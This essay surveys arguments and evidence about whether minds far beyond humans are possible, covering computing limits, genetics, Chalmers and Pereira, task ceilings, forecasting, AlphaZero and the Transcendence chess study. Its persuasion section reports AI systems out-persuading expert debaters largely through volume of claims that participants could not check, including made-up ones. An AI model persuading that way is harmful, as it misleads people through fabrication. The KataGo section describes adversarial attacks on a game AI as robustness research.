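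Real computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. The V100, a 2017 chip that Carlsmith uses as an example, does about 10^14 operations a second on 300 watts, so each operation takes roughly a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it is about 150 times as efficient as that chip. A participant in *Brain efficiency*, a LessWrong discussion, arrived at a similar factor of 100. Newer chips are more efficient, but for now machines can exceed the brain's computing power mainly by using more energy. By the same estimate, a gigawatt would run enough V100s to match about 300,000 brains.

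Two other limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit caps processing at about 10^50 bits a second per kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound implies that an object with the size and mass of a human brain can hold at most about 3 × 10^42 bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop operating at the limits of physics could perform 5 × 10^50 operations a second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

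Yet even that laptop couldn't play Go well through raw computation alone. There are about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and if the laptop had run since the beginning of the universe, it would have done only about 2 × 10^68 operations. AlphaGo beat the best human players on ordinary hardware because training had taught it which few moves were worth considering. Carlsmith's estimates likewise hold only "given the right software". Genewein and colleagues add that crude methods of approximating AIXI, the ideal agent, would need very rapidly growing computing power to produce steady gains in intelligence.

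Physics therefore leaves plenty of room for computation, but the right program might not exist. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, identifies only two things that no machine will ever do, however intelligent: break the laws of physics, and compute something that a Turing machine can't. Humans with pencil and paper face the same two limits, so on this view a greater mind's advantage would be reaching answers with far less time and effort. That could still be very large in practice.

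### The best possible human genome

People differ greatly in ability although their brains are much the same. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, by the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), opens with a remark by Enrico Fermi, who told a former student that he thought faster than the student did and that John von Neumann was faster than him by the same amount. Von Neumann's brain ran on about as much energy as anyone else's, so the typical brain can't be at the limit of what its size and energy allow.

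Hsu estimates how much more intelligent genes could make people. He thinks intelligence, like height, depends on about 10,000 genetic variants whose small effects mostly add up. The simplest version of the model treats each variant as a coin toss between a better and a worse form. With 10,000 tosses, the average person gets 5,000 better forms, and the standard deviation is 50. Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations. In general, N equal variants put the best possible genome √N standard deviations above the mean. The most intelligent of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean.

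The figure of 100 assumes that both forms are equally common, but Hsu thinks most of the variants are fairly rare and harmful. If each turned up in 10% of people, the average person would have 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 30. A person with none would then be 33 standard deviations above the mean instead of 100, which is still far beyond anyone who has lived.

The main objection is that no one has data in that range. Almost any curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so effects that add up among ordinary people may stop doing so long before 33 standard deviations. The same calculation gives absurd results for height. A man 100 standard deviations taller than average would be nearly nine metres tall and couldn't stand, because weight increases faster with height than bone strength does.

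Selective breeding can sometimes change a trait a great deal. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. But birds bred for such fast growth often have leg and heart problems.

Later genetic studies support Hsu's model better for height than for intelligence. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people found about 12,000 variants that together explained roughly 40% of the differences in height among people of European ancestry. Hsu expected data from about a million people to yield similar results for cognitive ability. Another 2022 study, of three million people, explained only 12% to 16% of the differences in years of education, a rough stand-in for cognitive ability.

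Even if the effects did keep adding up, nobody knows what a person 100 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 1,600, could do. The genetic argument makes it plausible that human brains could be considerably better than any that have existed, but it can't show that the best of them would have ideas the rest of us couldn't learn.

### Humanity as a candidate example

Humanity as a whole already does things that no individual could, such as building an airliner, which requires discovering the metals, designing the engines and writing the software. It is the closest existing thing to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and its brains together use only about 160 gigawatts. Humanity therefore shows that a physical system can achieve far more than one brain.

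A person's relation to humanity is very different from a dog's relation to humans. People produced all of humanity's knowledge, and other people can learn any part of it, while a dog can't learn any of it. A new employee at an aircraft factory can learn to design a turbine blade and could later move on to the software, though life is too short to learn everything. Humanity can do more than any one person, but nobody has shown that it has ideas its members couldn't grasp.

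Adding more people doesn't automatically produce a better mind. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had several strong young players to advise them. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Carlsmith similarly argues that companies are much more capable than individuals at work they can divide up, but still depend on what their members can think.

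Closer connections might change this. People convey about 39 bits of information a second when they talk, according to a 2019 study of 17 languages. The two halves of a brain communicate through some 200 million nerve fibres and behave as one mind. When surgeons cut those fibres to treat severe epilepsy, the halves could sometimes act independently. So whether several parts make up one mind may depend partly on how much information they can share. Machines could exchange far more than people do, and a group of them might become a single mind with ideas that none of its parts could have alone. Human groups are not evidence either way, because people have never been connected that closely.

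### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers tries to reach a species jump by a series of steps. Leaving aside his conditions about timing and disasters, his argument is:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
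4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it by copying its workings into a computer. The second premise depends on whether they reach human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve. According to a New Atlantis report on one of his talks, he counts neither brain emulation nor reproduction as extendible, and considers simulated evolution the most plausible route.

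This leaves a gap between the first two premises. Brain emulation is the method with the clearest guarantee of success, because the brain is a working example to copy. But a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind, so it needn't be more intelligent. Engineers could run it faster, but speed alone doesn't count towards AI+. Simulated evolution and machine learning are easier to extend, but no known example guarantees that they will reach human level.

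*Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, a LessWrong entry, suggests that programming would count as an extendible method because people seem able to improve all known software. But some improvements have a limit. Mathematicians have proved a minimum number of comparisons that a program needs to sort a list by comparing its items, and common programs already come close to it. The argument has to establish whether programs for thinking have a similar limit and, if so, how far above humans it is.

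The third premise relies on Good's idea that each generation of machines would design a better one. Chalmers assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, on some scale where percentages make sense, then after 25 generations the newest system is almost eleven times as intelligent as the first. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), no system will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

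Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind and thinks they are unlikely. He says that even among humans, a fairly small difference in ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, makes a large difference to what they can design. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), partly because ideas tend to become harder to find. By one estimate he cites, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Turing is also a weak example, because other people could learn his ideas and the gap between him and them is tiny compared with the one Chalmers needs.

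Chalmers's original paper drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Unlike the argument from the brain, the argument gives a reason to think that minds could get far above ours and not just slightly above. But that reason depends on the assumption that the gains don't shrink, and humans, the only designers of minds anyone has observed, have not yet completed the first step.

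### An anthropic argument against such minds

Pereira argues that the fact that he is human is evidence that humans will probably never create AI++. This is called anthropic reasoning because it treats one's own existence as evidence. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which three people each receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 others each receive one in a later century. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the century should bet on the later one, because if everyone does, 5,000 people win and only three lose.

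Pereira applies the same reasoning to minds. If superintelligent machines will one day have most of the conscious experience in the universe, it is surprising to find oneself a human. Animals present an obvious difficulty, since they vastly outnumber people, which makes it just as surprising not to be a mouse or a fish. Pereira deals with this by giving more weight to larger minds, on the grounds that a human has more conscious experience at any moment than a mouse does. The argument then runs:

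1. If anyone creates one AI++, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will have most of all the conscious experience there ever is.
3. People should reason as if their present experience were a random sample of all conscious experience, so they should expect minds like theirs to be fairly typical.
4. Therefore AI++ probably won't have most of it, and humans will probably not create AI++.

The effect can be very strong. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such machines will have 99.9% of all experience and a 50% chance that they will never exist. Ignoring animals, a randomly sampled experience has a 0.1% chance of being human in the first case and is certain to be human in the second. Finding oneself human then lowers the probability of the first case from 50% to about 0.1%.

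People can question the first two premises. For example, the machines might not be conscious, in which case their number would be irrelevant. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, yet brains are conscious. The third premise is the weakest. There is no agreed way to measure how much experience a mind has, and if minds aren't weighted by experience, humans are already so atypical that the argument fails.

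It is also unclear whether people should treat themselves as random samples in this way. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. If observers are weighted by their experience, as Pereira suggests, the future with superintelligent machines starts with a thousand times the weight because it contains a thousand times as much experience. This exactly cancels the reduction. The rival rule also has a strange consequence, since it favours theories with enormous numbers of observers before anyone has looked for them. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

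Pereira doesn't claim to have found anything that would prevent AI++, and suggests that it might be very hard to build or that humans might destroy themselves first. His argument is about how common such minds are, and has little bearing on whether they are possible. Even if they are possible, we would be as typical as he expects if every civilization that could build one died out or decided against it.

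## How much more intelligence could achieve

A mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs might still achieve little that we can't, if the tasks that matter have low ceilings. A ceiling is a level of performance that no amount of added intelligence can exceed. How far a task's ceiling lies above human performance depends on what makes the task hard. People already do some tasks perfectly. Other tasks have too many possibilities for any computer to search, depend on measurements that nobody can make, or require waiting for an experiment.

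### Tasks people already do perfectly

Noughts and crosses has only 765 possible positions, if rotations and reflections count as the same. A child can learn to play it without ever losing, so against that child a mind of any intelligence could do no better than draw. It might beat careless players more often than we do, by steering them towards positions where they tend to make mistakes.

Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 12, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always leave a multiple of four, so they can beat anybody.

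Ceilings this low are much rarer in the fields where people hope for or fear a superintelligence, such as medicine and military strategy.

### Too many possibilities to search

Suppose an engineer has to find the best setting for a row of switches, each either on or off, and can only do it by trying every combination. With n switches there are 2^n combinations. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need the following times:

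| Switches | Time to try every combination |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second |
| 40 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 13 days |
| 60 | 37 years |
| 100 | 40 trillion years |

Ten more switches multiply the work by 2^10 = 1,024, so a computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only about ten more in the same time. Even Lloyd's laptop, which would run at the limits of physics, would handle only 168 switches in a second.

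The systems theorist Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that, because of this kind of growth, no physical computer could search every possibility in a realistic situation. He says this applies even to finding the best possible 500-word answer to a question. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 texts of that length.

Yet people write good 500-word answers every day. In most tasks, a good approximation is enough, and it can be far better than anything humans achieve. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess. No superintelligence will ever play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching a vast tree of possible games. But chess programs examine only a tiny part of that tree, and their ratings are hundreds of points above any human's. So the impossibility of perfect play doesn't usefully limit how far a program can surpass us. Heylighen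 accepts that today's language models avoid such a search by learning from human writing what is relevant. His argument is about an imagined machine that weighs every option by its effect on a single goal.

### Errors that grow

Some systems, such as the weather, are hard to predict because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, because the error would need about ten more doublings to reach the same size. Measuring them a million times more precisely would add about 40 days, and adding a year would require about 10^55 times the precision.

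The gain is smaller still if small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose halving the starting error adds two days, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and so on. Then no improvement in measurement could add as much as four days.

A more intelligent mind could model the system better and make better use of its measurements, but it couldn't deduce measurements that nobody had made. It might not need them, however, because preparing for something doesn't always require predicting it. People can't forecast next month's storms, but they build houses that withstand them, and a more capable mind could prepare for many more things it couldn't predict.

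### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. A mind that designed the drug instantly would cut the total by only 20%, from ten years to eight. It could save much more by choosing better drugs to test. If one drug in ten passes its trials, a company must test ten on average to get one success. If half the mind's choices passed, it would need to test only two on average. It would still have to test at least one, unless it could simulate the human body precisely enough to do without patients. Genewein and colleagues list living organisms among the systems that may be impossible to simulate that precisely.

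New materials are easier to test, because a laboratory can make many small samples at once and speed up their ageing. If the reactions that damage an alloy double in speed with every 10-degree rise in temperature, an extra 50 degrees makes them 32 times as fast, and a test of thirty years' ageing takes less than a year. Engineers then have to check that the heat hasn't caused some other kind of damage, which may take further tests.

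Particle physics depends heavily on large machines. Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle in 1964, but it wasn't observed until 2012, using a collider 27 kilometres around. Faster thinking might have produced the prediction sooner or a cheaper design for the collider, but somebody would still have had to build the collider. Random error also shrinks only with the square root of the number of collisions, so a measurement ten times as precise needs a hundred times as many collisions.

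In most of these cases, the need for experiments delays an answer but doesn't prevent it. This is a reason to expect slower results from a superintelligence, but it doesn't imply that those results would stay close to ours.

### The case that humans are already near the ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have little room to improve at many important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the biggest human weakness is speed, which matters in chess but in few real-world tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that power over the environment is what matters, and that people gain it through technology, including AI. They therefore see no useful sense in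 which AI could be more intelligent than people who use it.

They believe that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves. For example, forecasts are often scored by squaring the gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, and nobody can do better. A forecaster who says 60% is 10 points off but will average 0.22, so almost all of both scores comes from chance.

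The size of the irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows, though. If a candidate seems to have a 70% chance of winning based on the published polls, someone who notices a pattern in them that everyone else has missed may be able to predict the result with near certainty. So the best score anyone has reached so far isn't necessarily the best possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, says both predictions are false or will soon be proved false. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the wider thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless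 and impossible".

### Persuasion experiments

The most thorough test of persuasion comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The human results were:

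| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, these debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

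The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as theirs. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

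In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

These results don't refute what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and very little by giving away part of £1. They had already objected to an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. A proper test would have to measure whether people can be persuaded to do something that clearly harms them, and few ethics committees would allow that.

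But the results count against the broader idea that experts are near the limit of persuasion. They also show that speed matters in at least one task outside games. However, an advantage from writing more in the same time resembles Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and is little evidence of a mind that thinks in ways we can't. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants had agreed to talk to strangers by text, and skilled negotiators or close friends might have done better than debaters.

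### Forecasting tournaments

AI improved quickly at forecasting during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still better than AI, but that AI could overtake them by mid-2027 on current trends. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. AI systems then took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

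*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, warns that tournaments like this are closer to exhibition matches than strict comparisons. It attributes the AI systems' success mainly to speed. In half an hour, they can do research that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says experts still think AI is worse than the top human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

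Company founders also claim large profits. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. Such claims are weaker evidence than tournament results, because founders whose systems lost money have little reason to talk about it.

If the best human forecasters were already near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be, we would expect AI to match them, so parity alone doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Their prediction will fail if AI becomes clearly better than the best humans, and one tournament win is too little evidence that it has. Ordinary forecasters are certainly not near the limit. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did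 60 days ahead.

Even if humans are near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion, a much greater mind could be better at other tasks. People are hardly better than dogs at fetching sticks. Someone who judged humans only by what dogs already do would see little room for improvement in almost anything, and would overlook medicine, writing and law. Forecasting and persuasion are tasks humans already do, so limits on them can't rule out important tasks we have never thought of, though the comparison with dogs doesn't show that such tasks exist.

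### Computing power and information

Heylighen gives a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. He agrees that more computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But most decisions concern systems whose future is uncertain, such as societies, markets and ecosystems, and he argues that reliable information about them is limited. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has a record of everyone's feelings and circumstances.

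He also argues that AI made its recent leap by absorbing knowledge people had collected over thousands of years, and that most of this knowledge has now been used. Improving its own program would make an AI more efficient but teach it nothing new about the world. To learn more, it would need to make observations and test its ideas, which he thinks people and machines will do best together.

Heylighen is right that thinking can't replace missing data, but a better mind can get more out of the data it has. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet to explain the difference. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for it, without any new measurement of Mercury. Nobody knows how many other explanations could come from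 data that people already have. A machine could also run experiments with robots or human helpers, so the need for observation would limit it less than a mind that could only think.

### What theory can rule out

Genewein and colleagues list six limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, and unlimited computing or memory in a finite space |
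| Real time | Early results from an experiment that no simulation can replace |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter, and instant construction of the others |
| Ignorance | Exact prediction or control based on incomplete or imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Exact solutions to problems that need too much computing |
| Logic | A proof of every mathematical truth, or a general test of whether programs finish |

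They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but say that we can seldom tell from these limits which abilities are out of reach. Nobody can use them to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. An exact solution may be impossible while an approximation does nearly as well, and often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it.

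They support this with a result about data compression. A program too short to reproduce a string of digits exactly may still reproduce it with some errors, and the number of errors depends on the string. No general method can work out that number in advance, because doing so would require running all the programs, starting with the shortest, and some never finish. The same difficulty affects prediction, because anyone who can predict the next digit doesn't need to store it.

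A program of a few hundred characters can print the first million digits of π. But those digits pass the usual tests of randomness, so a person who didn't recognize them might conclude that nothing shorter than the full list could describe them.

This result covers problems in general, but more is known about some particular ones. Suppose an engineer has a long list of conditions for the row of switches. Each condition gives positions for three switches and is met if at least one of those switches is in its given position. Setting every switch by tossing a coin meets seven eighths of the conditions on average, because there is only a 1/8 chance that all three switches in a condition are wrong. In 1997, the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can be guaranteed to beat this by any fixed margin, even when every condition can be met. The proof assumes, as most computer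 scientists believe, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

A greater mind that had to work fast could therefore guarantee no better result than flipping a coin does. But a guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible lists, and existing programs do far better on many lists that come up in practice. Theorems like this give little support to the claim that ageing will always be incurable, or to the claim that a superintelligence would certainly cure it.

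### Where progress could stop

AI progress might stop long before it reached any of these limits. Ord lists six levels where it could stop. He doesn't discuss the comparison with dogs, so the last column below applies his list to it.

| What stops progress | Ord's reason | Room for a species jump |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments and may face systems that nobody can predict | Yes, if such a mind is possible at all |
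| Resources | The solar system has only one star | Very probably, if such a mind is possible |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | Probably, since a machine can use more chips |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far below the best program for the same computer | Unknown |
| Training data | The available data leave out much of what people know, especially what they can't put into words | Perhaps in some fields |
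| The starting AI | The first system may have flaws that its successors can't overcome | Unknown, since progress could stop anywhere |

Resources are unlikely to be what prevents a species jump. The Sun gives off enough power for about 2 × 10^25 human brains.

A shortage of data would probably limit a system more in some fields than in others. In mathematics and chess, a system can produce its own examples and check the results, so it could keep improving after it had learned everything people had written down. It can't easily do this in diplomacy. A mind that far surpassed us only in mathematics might have ideas that no human could learn, but its lead would be much narrower than our lead over dogs.

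If flaws in the starting AI stopped progress, we would learn little about what is possible, because a different starting AI might get further. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence, or that all such explosions would end at the same level.

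## What present AI systems show about exceeding humans

Programs already beat every human at some tasks, and a few learned to do so without human examples. How strongly such a result supports the possibility of a mind far beyond ours depends on how far ahead of humans the system is, how much else it can do, and whether it needed human examples.

### Programs that taught themselves games

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese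 relative of chess.

AlphaZero starts with only the rules and a network of random numbers. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it explores possible continuations, guided by p and v, and records in what proportions π it tried each move.
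2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network to make (z − v)² − π · log p smaller, with a small penalty for large numbers in the network.

The first term shifts the estimate towards what actually happened. The second shifts the network's first guesses towards the moves that looked best after searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

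After four hours of training on about 5,000 specialized chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a chess program already far above any human. In a match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to eight with two draws, a lead of about 400 points. In the chess match, Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many positions a second, but AlphaZero was better at choosing which ones to examine.

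So a system can surpass humans at a task without any human examples. But games are unusually favourable for this, because the rules allow unlimited practice and always determine who won. AlphaZero's chess also seems to be a more advanced form of the chess people already played. Silver and colleagues found that it had independently discovered each of the 12 openings that people play most, and the grandmasters who studied its puzzles could learn from them.

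Each trained player was also very narrow. The same learning method worked for all three games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Beating a Go program with bad Go

KataGo is a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The new program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

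A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo, a Go program, to form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

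The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, whom the professionals KataGo beats would easily beat. A system that gives each player a single rating, such as Elo, can't represent these circular results.

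Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's opponent had an unfair advantage because it had practised on an exact copy of KataGo. No human champion has ever faced an opponent with that advantage, and one who did might turn out to have weaknesses too. But Pelrine beat programs whose networks he had no access to, using a trick that wouldn't fool an amateur player.

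KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The new version resisted the original attacker, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs:

- **More practice with rings.** By December 2023, KataGo had done more than twice as much of this practice. A new attacker still won 91% of games, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Another used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the version of May 2024, although KataGo examined some 65,000 positions per move.
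- **An arms race.** Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games after less than 5% as much training as the defender had had.
- **A different kind of network.** They trained a professional-level Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Rings beat it as well, so the old type of network wasn't the cause.

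The repairs helped somewhat. The defender from the arms race was harder to exploit when it searched more, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,000 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect the underlying problem is self-play, since an opponent that thinks exactly like the program will rarely expose what both have overlooked.

How each side deals with its weaknesses matters here, as it does with dogs' better sense of smell. After a short explanation, a beginner can defend a ring and will recognize the danger when the ring is larger or has a different shape. KataGo practised against rings in a vast number of games and still lost to variations that look almost the same to people. It plays ordinary games far better than humans, but it understands this part of Go less well than a beginner.

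### A chess model better than its teachers

Language models first learn by imitating human writing. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model trained this way can outperform the people it imitates. They trained small language models to predict the next character in records of online games, using only games by players rated below a certain limit. They did not show the models a board or tell them the rules.

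The models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and from players rated up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. But the model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 was rated no higher than those players.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. If k players contributed to the data, a model that imitates them perfectly learns the average of their habits:

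f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x. A model that chose its moves at random with these probabilities would do only as well as the players do on average, so it couldn't do better than the best of them. But a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a very low temperature the model nearly always makes the most common move. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position, and the other 60% are split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copied these proportions would be right 40% of the time, but one that made the most common move would always be right in that position.

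This works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of the players fell into the same trap, the model would fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is roughly why the third model didn't improve. A player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who sometimes blunders at random, and a vote removes random blunders. But players rated 1,500 tend to lack the same knowledge, so random blunders don't explain the gap between them and players rated 2,000. Consistent with this, moves in common positions were less varied in the third group's games. The explanation also assumes that the model meets positions like those in its training data.

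A system that learns from human examples can therefore surpass the people who provided them. A vote can also combine people with different strengths. In the same way, a language model might combine the best chemist's chemistry with the best statistician's statistics and become better than any individual at nearly every task, which is the second of the four levels of "smarter than humans". It could do this without having any new ideas. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

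Imitation is also only part of how developers train language models. After it, for example, they have the models attempt problems in mathematics or programming and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. This training resembles AlphaZero's method, and it should work best where checking is easy and reliable. Genewein and colleagues report that such later stages of training have started to use more computing power than imitation.

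### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a more fundamental limit called the abstraction barrier, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, proposed. On this hypothesis, AI systems can absorb and recombine human concepts but can't form new basic ones, because that takes a being that experiences the world and can connect symbols to it. The systems would surpass us in speed and memory but never in the kinds of ideas they have. Their rapid progress on tests would also be misleading, since people wrote the tests and can check the answers.

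They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model that learned from as much text as usual, but whose scientific knowledge stopped before Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is surely right, but no person in 1650 could have done it either, because it took more than two centuries and many experiments that nobody had yet thought of. A model that failed this test might still be as good at science as any human. To show that AI lacks something people have, the test would need a shorter step that some person took using what was known at the time.

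AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it started with only the rules of chess and developed an understanding of openings and sacrifices. Lerchner could answer that a board game comes with its basic symbols, such as the bishop, already defined, whereas scientists had to work out that electrons exist. His claim that forming concepts requires experience is harder to assess, because philosophers don't agree on what experience is or whether a machine could have it.

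Even if there is such a barrier, AI could still progress a great deal. Genewein and colleagues point out that millions of human-level systems working together might outperform any human organization. Such a group would meet their definition of superintelligence, but it might never produce an idea that humans couldn't learn. They also suggest that systems might get past the barrier by learning directly from measurements and experiments. New concepts would then arrive only as fast as experiments could test them.

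### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun building models like the one in the thought experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that learned only from text written before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of later events were to the model. Another of their research questions, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He asked whether a model whose knowledge ended in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Testing their own model can't settle this, because many books had explained relativity by 1931.

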